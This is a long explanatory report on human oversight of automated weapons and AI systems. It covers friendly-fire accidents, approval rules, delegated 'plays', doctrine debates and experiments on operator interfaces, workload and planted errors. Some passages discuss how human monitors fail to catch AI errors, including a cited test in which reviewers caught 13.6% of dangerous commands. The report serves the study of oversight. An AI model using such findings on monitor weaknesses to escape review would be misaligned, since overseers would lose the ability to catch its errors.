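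Researchers tend to study the same disasters. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems, has four case studies: the Patriot accidents, the shootdowns of the Iranian and Ukrainian airliners, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. Researchers can't tell from such cases which conditions make a mistake more likely unless they also look at days when nothing went wrong. For example, if a crew with a broken radio shot down an airliner, other crews with the same problem may have held their fire.

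These cases also do not show that people would do better without automation. In March 2026, friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was thought to be responsible. If so, a pilot may have made the mistake, not the crew of an automated missile battery.

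Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a decision. The War Zone reports that the Gettysburg investigation judged the captain against the "totality of information available". The Navy had months to assemble that information, while the captain had to get it from a confused team during an attack. Some of the details that now look decisive were probably mixed in with many that turned out not to matter.

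An organization that investigates an accident may also be accountable for it. Iran investigated its own armed forces, and the US Navy redacted many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg, including some about accountability. Such findings can still have value. Marine Corps Times quotes Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepting that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from poor equipment and limited training. But such an inquiry deserves caution when it puts most of the blame on the operator.

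Near misses would be a better source of evidence if armed forces recorded them consistently. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot crews nearly fired on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the war left the Army more confident in automatic mode. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire, and the public knows about that decision only because the ship had already fired at two others.

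## Which actions should need a person's approval

The two cruiser accidents showed that an approval rule can't ensure good judgment by itself. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September 2026. They said human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported targeting, because the software leaves people less time to intervene. Every approval uses up attention, so designers have to choose which actions are worth it.

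### Two threats to one ship

Suppose a warship's radar detects a cruise missile coming over the horizon, 27 kilometers away. The missile flies a few meters above the water at 300 meters per second and will hit in 90 seconds. The ship has to destroy it at least six kilometers away. The missile will reach that point after 70 seconds, and an interceptor takes ten seconds to get there. If the software needs another ten seconds to confirm the track, the crew has 50 seconds to decide. If a check takes 20 seconds, one person has time to check a single missile. But if four missiles arrive together, that person can finish only two checks before it is too late to fire at the others.

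An hour later, the radar picks up an aircraft 100 kilometers away that does not answer the ship's identification signal. It flies at 250 meters per second, and the captain wants to decide before it comes within 25 kilometers. That gives the crew five minutes to check whether it is climbing or descending, call it by radio, look up airline schedules and ask a nearby ship.

### Automate the analysis further than the choice

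When mistakes would have grave consequences, designers can let software gather and analyze most of the information but leave people to choose the action. Parasuraman and colleagues gave similar advice when they proposed their four stages of automation. The laboratory evidence fits this advice, since people seemed to cope worst with automation failures when the automation had begun choosing actions, but few experiments tested this directly.

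This division of work makes good sense for the unidentified aircraft. Software can calculate whether the aircraft is climbing, which the crew of the Vincennes got wrong. It can also compare the track with airline schedules faster than a person can.

But a wrong analysis can mislead the person deciding, as Patriot's missile symbol did in the Tornado case. The ship's software should therefore report "no reply to the identification signal" rather than "hostile", since a broken transponder also sends no reply.

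If a person had to make the choice, two of the four missiles would get no response. The rule works only for decisions that leave the person time to look at the analysis.

### Keep approval for grave actions that leave time

A designer can sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is to judge:

| | Time for a real check | No time for a real check |
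|---|---|---|
| **Grave or hard to undo** | A person approves each action | A person sets narrow limits in advance, or forbids the action |
| **Minor and easy to undo** | The machine acts and reports | The machine acts and reports |

An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A ship can correct a wrong turn, but if it switches on a powerful radar and reveals its position, the enemy will still know where it was after it switches the radar off.

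The best evidence for dropping minor approval requests comes from Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which people became less careful as the number of requests grew. Fewer minor requests should leave people more alert to the serious ones. However, the test did not measure whether alertness recovers once the minor requests stop, and someone who gets one serious request a month may be out of practice.

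Simple arithmetic helps with the unidentified aircraft. Suppose a hostile aircraft would kill 30 sailors if the ship let it through, while shooting down an airliner would kill 200 passengers. If p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, firing costs fewer lives on average only when

p × 30 > (1 − p) × 200

The captain would have to be at least 87% sure that a contact is an enemy before firing. In the earlier example of a fleet with faulty identification equipment, only one silent contact in 11, or 9%, was an enemy. Silence alone is therefore far too weak to justify a shot, and the captain should use the five minutes to look for better evidence. The law of war also requires precautions that this calculation doesn't include.

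The missile is a different case because there is less time for a check and a check would add less. Almost nothing harmless flies a few meters above the sea at 300 meters per second, so a person who studied the track for another minute would probably reach the same answer.

Sorting actions by target type can fail when the software misidentifies the target. If a ship fires automatically at missiles but needs approval to fire at aircraft, the software must first determine which of the two it has detected. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the ship fires without approval from the person who was supposed to catch that mistake. Designers can reduce this risk by sorting on measurements such as height and speed, which are harder to get wrong than a label, and by referring borderline cases to a person.

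Proposed legislation in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require the Pentagon to categorize autonomous weapons and AI tools by the level of human judgment needed to limit harm to its personnel and to civilians. This is close to the sorting principle, but it applies to whole systems. A ship's combat system can fire at both missiles and aircraft, so a single category would be too strict for missiles or too loose for aircraft. It would be better to categorize each kind of action separately.

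### Decide in advance when there will be no time

If nobody can judge an attack as it happens, a person can still decide beforehand what the machine may attack, where and for how long. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman worked out a general method for this kind of delegation in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They took the idea from sports teams, whose coaches can call a "play" by name because the players have already rehearsed it.

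A play is a named task, defined the same way for the operator and the software, with a goal and a hierarchy of smaller tasks. "Follow that boat", for instance, might consist of approaching, keeping a distance, filming and returning. The operator can call the play and leave the details to the software, or add instructions at any level, such as which drone to send or how low it may fly. The software then works out a plan that follows the instructions, or reports that none exists.

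Operators can therefore choose how much attention to give each task. They can call the play and move on when they are busy, or specify more when something about the boat worries them. On the ten-level scale of automation, a designer fixes a machine's level for each decision, whereas plays let operators change the division of work from one task to the next.

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people directed up to eight robots. Those who could use both plays and direct route commands generally did better than those who had only one. The much larger swarm in the OFFSET exercise also used prepared tactics that one signal could start. Both results concern movement and search, so they provide good evidence that plays save attention but little evidence about choosing whom to attack.

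The ship's captain might prepare a play called "missile defense, northeast". For the next 30 minutes, the system may fire at any object in the northeast quarter that is within 27 kilometers, below 30 meters and faster than 250 meters per second. It must refer everything else to the captain. The captain can spend several minutes comparing these limits with the flight plans of friendly aircraft, and the system can then respond to all four missiles without a separate check for each. The unidentified aircraft is flying far above the altitude limit, so the system must refer it to the captain.

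Armed forces have long used weapons of this sort. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. Its designers had excluded surface ships as targets. People had made all their decisions beforehand, when they designed the sensor and chose where to lay the mine.

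Delegating decisions to a machine works only as well as the limits set on what it may do. Patriot's criteria for identifying an enemy missile were broad enough to include the Tornado, and they would have been even more dangerous if the system could fire without the crew's approval.

### Let authority change, but at moments the crew can recognize

A ship on a quiet crossing can require a person's approval for every shot, but during an attack the delay could get it sunk. The machine's authority to act without approval therefore has to change with circumstances. Researchers call automation "adaptable" if a person makes the change and "adaptive" if the machine does, for example when it detects that the operator has too much to do.

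Miller and Parasuraman preferred adaptable automation because the person stays in charge and knows what has changed. But the person has to make the switch, probably when they have the least attention to spare. Adaptive automation avoids this but needs a reliable measure of overload. The rough workload estimates from the OFFSET exercise would have been a poor basis for deciding when a machine may fire.

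Either kind can leave people confused about who is doing what, as in the mode error that led a Patriot battery to shoot down a Navy F/A-18. Each additional mode creates another chance for such a mistake.

A cautious version for the ship would have only two states. Normally every shot needs approval. After a warning of attack, the captain can start the missile play, which ends after 30 minutes unless the captain renews it. The system announces five minutes ahead that the play will end, so that the play does not lapse during an attack. The crew suspends the play if friendly aircraft enter the area or the identification equipment fails, and a new shift confirms the settings aloud. These last steps might have helped the new shift on the Gettysburg.

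Deveraux suggests a looser arrangement for a swarm of small drones that protects ground troops by ramming enemy drones and aircraft. An operator would normally supervise the swarm on a tablet, but if the unit came under attack or was about to be overrun, the commander could end this supervision so that the operator could join the fight. The swarm would then be unsupervised when the situation was most confused and friendly aircraft might be coming to help. The arrangement would be easier to justify if the swarm were also restricted to fewer kinds of target at that moment, for example only small drones.

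### Human control, human judgment and human command

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike. In 2021, it called for new treaty rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants other autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians, and only if a person can supervise them and step in. It would also limit their types of target and the area, duration and scale of their use.

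The ICRC therefore wants close human control but does not insist on approval of each shot. The British organization Article 36 went further in 2013 by calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Others have since adopted the phrase, though not always with that meaning. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, reports that 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain also uses the phrase, but says it can achieve such control through whatever human involvement suits the context.

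The United States prefers the word "judgment". The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every case.

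Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive leaves unclear what an appropriate level is and who decides. Deveraux is much friendlier to autonomous weapons but makes a similar complaint, noting that "appropriate" occurs nearly two dozen times in a short document. The Pentagon has a point that one level can't suit both a seabed mine and a missile battery. But it could still require each commander to record the level for each mission, so that investigators could compare it with what happened.

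The directive is also under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the update was still pending in late July. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned the defense secretary in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might deliberately trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded military systems (Gallego, 2026).

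Congress may write the rule's main phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included the phrase in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, along with a requirement that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Enacting the phrase would make the rule harder for a president to withdraw, but it would not make the rule clearer.

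Officials sometimes promise more than the directive requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could mean that a person approves every strike or only the overall mission. Tan adds that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can technically act alone. In such cases only policy keeps a person in the decision, so a policy change could remove that person without any change to the weapon.

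Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would instead judge human involvement by the commander's orders. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They start from mission command, which many Western armies say they follow. Under it, a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues use the definitions in Australian doctrine, where command includes responsibility and accountability, while control is narrower and means ensuring that others carry out orders. They expect the human role to move from control toward command as machines become more capable.

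Deveraux turns a similar idea into four "pillars":

- **Certification:** The people who plan and carry out missions with autonomous weapons get special training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** Policy states which commanders may release which weapons. More controversial ones need a higher headquarters, but not so high that nobody can use them in time.
- **Restrictions:** Each plan sets the area, the targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
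- **Accountability:** Units report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps with a shared database like the military's records of aviation mishaps.

Under this framework, a trained and certified staff that plans a lawful attack has already exercised appropriate judgment, even if nobody approves the individual target. Deveraux concludes that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it. But this is true of every weapon, including a landmine that kills a farmer 20 years later. Under such a broad definition, having a human in the loop is no safeguard. Protection depends on the mission's restrictions, and a mission with poor restrictions would be dangerous however well qualified its planners were.

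The three approaches differ less over the ship's missile defense than their slogans suggest. It attacks objects, not people, in a small area and for a short time, and the crew can stop it, so it comes close to satisfying even the ICRC's limits. Deveraux regards such defenses as widely accepted. The approaches disagree mainly about weapons that search for targets for hours in enemy territory, and about targeting people. The ICRC would ban machines from targeting people, whereas Deveraux sees no technical reason software could not learn to recognize a fighter by weapon, uniform and location, and expects it to handle surrender eventually.

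### Cases that nobody foresaw

The person who sets the limits for a delegated weapon cannot foresee every case it will meet. Deveraux imagines armed drones that circle over an enemy supply road and may attack any group of three or more vehicles. A column of ambulances or several families fleeing in trucks would match this rule. The planner could add an exception for ambulances and still not think of the trucks. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that telling legitimate targets from others depends on context, often political context.

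Armies handle this problem with people by relying on subordinates to understand what their orders are for. A lieutenant ordered to stop all traffic on a road will probably still let an ambulance through. Hepworth and colleagues note that Australian doctrine gives subordinates a duty to use their initiative. A machine may follow the wording of its limits and defeat their purpose. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet a number of the principles of mission command, which suggests that a machine is only partly comparable to a trusted subordinate.

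Defenders of delegation can reply that approval does not remove surprises either. The person at the button meets the same unforeseen case with less time to think. A planner also doesn't need to imagine every surprise in order to make surprises rare. If harmless things that match the criteria turn up at a steady rate, then

expected wrong attacks = rate × area × duration

Suppose one such case occurs per 100,000 square kilometers per hour. The ship's play covers a quarter circle of about 570 square kilometers for half an hour, so the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.003, or about one in every 350 uses. For a weapon that searches 5,000 square kilometers for eight hours, the expected number is 0.4. The objection is that nobody knows the true rate in advance, but halving the area or the duration halves the expected number of wrong attacks whatever the rate is.

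American defense leaders once reasoned similarly. In the 1990s, the Air Force and the Army developed a small munition that could search an area for vehicles and attack them by itself. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux cites, wrote that its tests succeeded but the Pentagon never fielded it. Leaders considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions.

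The reply works well for the ship, whose crew would see the first mistaken shot and could suspend the play. It is much weaker for munitions far behind enemy lines. Deveraux accepts that many of their strikes would go unobserved and that people might not even know a strike had happened. Nobody could then correct a bad limit after the first mistake, so 50 munitions with the same instructions could repeat it, and investigators could not hold anyone accountable for an attack they never heard of.

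The 2023 directive addresses part of this problem. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a set time and area, and Deveraux explains that a weapon unable to do so must get new guidance, return to base or destroy itself. But this wouldn't stop a weapon from attacking a column of refugees within that time and area. A limit on the number of attacks would help more, because the weapon would have to stop after one or two strikes until a person had seen the results. Where the enemy jams the radio, this would mean giving up some attacks on real targets to keep an unforeseen mistake from happening 50 times.

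## Interfaces, workload limits and training for operators

The captain in the earlier example has five minutes to judge an unidentified aircraft. How well the crew uses that time depends on what the screen shows and how much else they have to handle. Designers can improve both, but every measure takes time, requires more staff or introduces new kinds of error.

### Showing the machine's reasons

Researchers use the term transparency for giving the operator the information behind a system's request. With the request "follow boat 3", for example, a coast drone can report that the boat is fast and unlit, and that spray hid it for half of the recording. The operator can then check each reason against the video instead of having to work out from it why the boat is suspicious.

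Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested agent transparency with people who directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered a second. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants saw the plans alone, with reasons, or with reasons and a note on what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The results below come from Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, a review for Australia's defense department.

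| What the screen showed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Three in every eight recommendations were wrong, so by these figures the share of correct decisions rose from 68% to 86%. Participants took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise.

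The experiment favoured transparency because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a smuggler may also give false reasons. The software was also wrong far more often than anyone would accept in service. If it were right 95% of the time and people still rejected 11% of its good plans, then out of every 1,000 plans they would reject about 105 good ones and about 40 bad ones. People would presumably reject fewer plans from more reliable software, but they might then miss more of its errors.

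In a larger experiment, a more transparent display did not help people catch the software's errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that 131 students each completed 200 missions, with 25 seconds to accept or reject advice that was right 75% of the time. The more transparent display showed the software's calculation, so an attentive student could see, for example, that the software had ignored rain on a vehicle's route. With this display, students accepted more of the right advice, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree overall.

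This is a serious drawback for oversight, since a reviewer's job is to catch errors. The two experiments' results may differ because Mercado's participants could check a plan against information the software hadn't used, while the students had to notice that something was missing from a graph. If so, reasons help most when the operator has information the machine lacks.

Deadlines are a further problem. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per decision in a similar task. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and raised workload. Showing reasons improved accuracy, but not enough to offset the harm.

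Extra detail can also make explanations less useful. In one experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, people guided a convoy using software that suggested route changes. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the time of each report, the benefit disappeared, perhaps because people weren't sure how to interpret an hour-old report. Two of the three studies that measured response time found no slowing, but in an experiment from the third, people spent longer at each checkpoint when the screen showed reasons.

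A simpler idea is to label each recommendation with the machine's confidence. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw such a label. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. The labels made no overall difference to the students' accuracy. When the machine was less confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer. An earlier study of pilots found a benefit, but its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could gain by rejecting it.

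### Taking over a task when the operator is overloaded

Adaptive automation needs a trigger, a condition under which the computer takes over a task. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, describe possible triggers including critical events, bodily signals and a drop in the operator's performance. Events can serve as triggers only if somebody foresaw them, and performance drops only after the operator has begun to miss things. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that researchers commonly use workload that is "too high or too low" as the trigger, although they find this difficult to define.

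To test a performance trigger, Parasuraman and colleagues had 16 people supervise a simulated drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. Participants had six seconds to identify each target and five to answer each radio call. They also restarted or rerouted the robot when it stopped, and reported when an icon moved on a map. Halfway through, the computer checked how many of the map changes each person had noticed. If the figure was below 50%, software took over identifying targets. In a comparison condition, the software took over at the same moment for everyone. The results for the second half of the missions, with workload rated for each mission as a whole, were:

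| | No aid | Aid for everyone | Aid triggered by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The researchers credit the performance trigger with a 54% improvement in noticing map changes over the aid for everyone, but their own averages give 35%. A bigger problem is that almost everybody fell below the threshold, so the trigger switched the aid on in 60 of 64 missions. People in the two conditions therefore nearly always got the same software at the same moment, and it is hard to see why the trigger would have made such a difference. The experiment is good evidence that taking a task away frees attention for other tasks, but weak evidence that a computer should choose when to do it.

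The choice of which task to automate also matters. Here the software took over distinguishing enemies from unknown objects, the judgment an armed force would most want a person to make. A safer design would automate the radio calls and leave identifying targets to the operator.

### Tracking where the operator looks

An operator may miss a warning on a large display because it appears away from where they are looking. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested software that tracks the operator's gaze. If the operator did not look at an important change within three seconds, the software added a message, a color change or a blinking box. It added nothing when the operator had already looked, which kept needless alerts off the screen.

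The 25 participants, mostly students with military training, protected a simulated convoy with the help of three computer-controlled drone operators. Each completed one mission with the aid and one without. Their scores combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and their reports of late strikes. On average, scores were higher with the aid (p = 0.013), but the improvement was clear only among participants who had the aid in their second mission. Those who had it first did about equally well in both.

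Practice could explain this pattern. People who had the aid second benefited from both practice and the aid in that mission, while the others had the aid in their first mission and practice in their second. If the aid helped about as much as one practice mission, the first group would improve a lot and the second would show no difference, as happened. Jei and colleagues also suggest that the aid may work better for people who already know the task, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

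The aid did not significantly change how long people took to make their first decision after an interruption. Most people (88%) said they had not noticed the cues. They may have thought the cues were part of the ordinary display, but the finding makes it less certain that the cues caused the improvement.

The equipment also has limits. The researchers discarded two participants' aided missions because they could not calibrate the eye tracker. Visual cues are useless to someone facing away from the screen. An eye tracker also records only where people look, not whether they understand what they see. A crew member on the Vincennes could have looked at the airliner's altitude and still believed that it was descending.

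### Ordering and spacing requests

Software can also put the most urgent requests first. In the earlier queue of 20 machines, each request waits an average of 40 seconds before the operator begins. Suppose the software marks one request in ten as urgent, and the operator finishes the current check before taking any urgent requests ahead of the rest. The standard formula for queues with priorities then gives an average wait of 14 seconds for urgent requests and 43 seconds for the others.

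This advantage shrinks if the software marks too many requests as urgent. If it marks half of them urgent, those wait 20 seconds and the rest wait 60. The software must also recognize urgency correctly, because a request it wrongly ranks last may expire before the operator sees it.

Spacing out requests helps when they can be delayed. Twenty machines that took turns would send one request every 30 seconds, and if each check took exactly 20 seconds, no request would have to wait. Routine questions, such as whether to approve a new search pattern, can be delayed, but a request about a speeding boat cannot. Spacing also limits how often the software interrupts operators, which matters because *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* found in an experiment that rapid prompting overloaded them.

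Conklin, Gao and North (2026) go further in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, proposing to change which alerts reach a person according to how busy that person is likely to be. They designed the system for a submarine technician who also monitors the security of a network with nearly a thousand nodes. They cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, which found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, 83% of them false. At 20 seconds each, one day's alerts would take about 25 hours to review.

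The system would estimate the load on the control room from the submarine's own data instead of measuring the technician's workload directly. It would rate the load high if, for example, the boat was at periscope depth, had more than 15 vessels nearby or had maneuvered at least three times in an hour. When the load was high, software would handle more of the minor alerts and show the technician only the riskiest step in its analysis of the others. The system would separately track how exposed the boat was to a cyberattack. An open communications link would lower the threshold for showing an alert, even if the crew was busy.

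Keeping the two estimates separate is sensible, because a crew may be busiest when an attack would do the most harm. But Conklin and colleagues report no test and describe the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review as a hypothesis. An exhausted technician on a quiet, deep voyage would count as having plenty of capacity. An enemy could also force the boat to maneuver, which would raise the workload estimate and hide minor alerts from the crew. To guard against hiding too much, the proposed system would keep every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly make the technician review a sample.

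### Caps and spare operators

Better screens and queues can't help an operator who has no time left. A cap on utilization, such as the 70% rule, leaves some spare time, but the cap has to be lower when requests expire quickly.

In the simple approval queue described earlier, each check takes 20 seconds and each machine sends one request every ten minutes. If requests lapse after 60 seconds and the commander accepts 10% of answers arriving late, one operator can oversee only seven machines and is busy 23% of the time. If requests can wait ten minutes, the same standard allows 27 machines, but the operator would be busy 90% of the time, so the 70% rule would reduce the number to 21. A designer should therefore calculate both limits and use the lower one.

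Capping an operator's workload leaves machines idle or requires more staff. Someone other than the operator also has to enforce the cap, because operators misjudge their own limits, as they did in the larger maze experiment.

A spare operator can handle bursts of requests that a workload cap based on averages doesn't account for. When two operators share the requests from 40 machines, each request waits 16 seconds on average before someone begins work on it. A third operator cuts the wait to about two seconds, but this requires 50% more staff, and each operator would be busy only 44% of the time.

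As with any shared queue, the spare operator must already know the situation, so they have to follow events throughout the shift, perhaps while reviewing some of the cases the software has handled alone. Extra people also have to coordinate, which took up much of the four-person drone team's time in Porat and colleagues' experiment.

### Practice with failures

Operators who have seen a system fail tend to be better at detecting later failures. Training can show them that first failure in a simulator, where a missed error harms nobody. An instructor might freeze a position display, display a friendly aircraft with a missile symbol, or switch off an aid halfway through a task. Patriot crews, by contrast, learned mainly to react quickly and trust the system.

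An employer can also plant errors in ordinary work. Suppose a coast operator handles 72 requests an hour and the software adds one false request for every 50 real ones. Checking the false requests, at 25 seconds each, would take 1% of the operator's time. In 40 hours the operator would see about 58 of them. If the operator caught 60%, the true detection rate would be roughly 47% to 73%, which is imprecise but much more informative than an approval rate.

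Planted errors can distort the work they measure. If the software is normally wrong once in 50 requests, the planted errors double the number that the operator sees. By the threshold rule in the mathematical models, the operator should then reject requests on about half as much evidence, which will block more correct actions. Supervisors would also have to make the planted errors resemble real ones, or operators will learn to recognize only the planted ones.

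Planting errors is too dangerous with a loaded weapon, as the Patriot launch at a false missile track showed. Planted errors belong in systems where software can reliably cancel an action after an operator approves it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used them this way for measurement, but it did not cover whether finding such errors makes people more careful afterward.

### Overseeing as a job

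Better tools may do little good if operators misunderstand the job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience to check an AI system's grades. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, then realized they could not finish. Some described feeling bored, tired or useless.

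The groups then designed better screens on paper. All wanted to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on a few, such as those of students who had just failed. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it encouraged people to regrade everything. One participant wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in".

Confidence labels may be more useful for choosing which decisions a person should check than for informing decisions that a person has to make anyway. Suppose half of the 82 grades are labeled 90% confident and half 60%, and both labels are accurate. Someone with time to check only 41 grades could check the less certain half, which would contain 80% of the errors. A random selection of 41 would contain half of the errors on average.

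Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes jobs satisfying and listed 12 points for designers to consider, including varied work, a clear role and feedback on the effect of each correction. Their data show how 12 people approached the task and what they wanted. Nobody built the screens or measured whether they would help people catch more errors. Some of the suggestions would be a poor fit for weapons. A system without an accept button can't require approval for each shot. The researchers also warn that an AI with a humanlike personality, which some participants wanted, could bias the people checking it.

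*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader framework. To monitor a system, people need the right information, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and an action they can still take in time. The framework also distinguishes people who watch events as they happen from those who look for patterns over weeks and those who enforce the rules.

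Looking for patterns in the requests drones send could save a lot of attention. If a third of the coast drones' requests were about buoys that the software had mistaken for boats, correcting that fault would save the operator ten minutes an hour without any improvement to the operator's screen.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on four cases, including air traffic control and hiring. In the hiring case, they wrote down who did what and found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They did not measure whether the template improves oversight in practice.

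### Evidence for each measure

The deadlines in this table come from simulations, not from real operations.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Size of effect | Tested under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing reasons and uncertainty (Mercado and colleagues) | Experiment | Wrong plans rejected rose from 55% to 81% | Researchers timed decisions but did not compare deadlines |
| Showing reasons (2024 experiment) | Experiment with 131 students | More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice rejected | 25-second limit |
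| Showing reasons (Tatasciore and Loft) | Experiment | Better accuracy, but no protection against a shorter deadline | Yes, 12 seconds compared with 25 |
| Confidence labels | Experiment with 131 students | No overall gain | 25-second limit |
| Software takes over a task | Experiment with 16 people | Map changes noticed rose from 23% to between 43% and 58% | Yes, limits of five and six seconds |
| Cues based on eye tracking | Experiment with 25 people | Perhaps as much as one practice mission | Partly, in a mission that kept moving |
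| Urgent requests first | Calculation | Urgent wait falls from 40 to 14 seconds | No |
| Alerts filtered by estimated load | Proposal | Not measured | No |
| Cap on machines per person | Calculation and maze experiment | Best scores with four to six vehicles in the maze | Yes, eight-minute missions |
| Spare operator | Calculation | Average wait falls from 16 to 2 seconds | No |
| Planted errors | Calculation and coding test | 13.6% of dangerous commands caught; effect on later care not measured | No |
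| Redesigning the reviewer's job | Workshops with 12 people | Not measured | 20 minutes for 82 answers, but no urgent decisions |
| Oversight framework and template | Proposal tried on four cases | Not measured | No |
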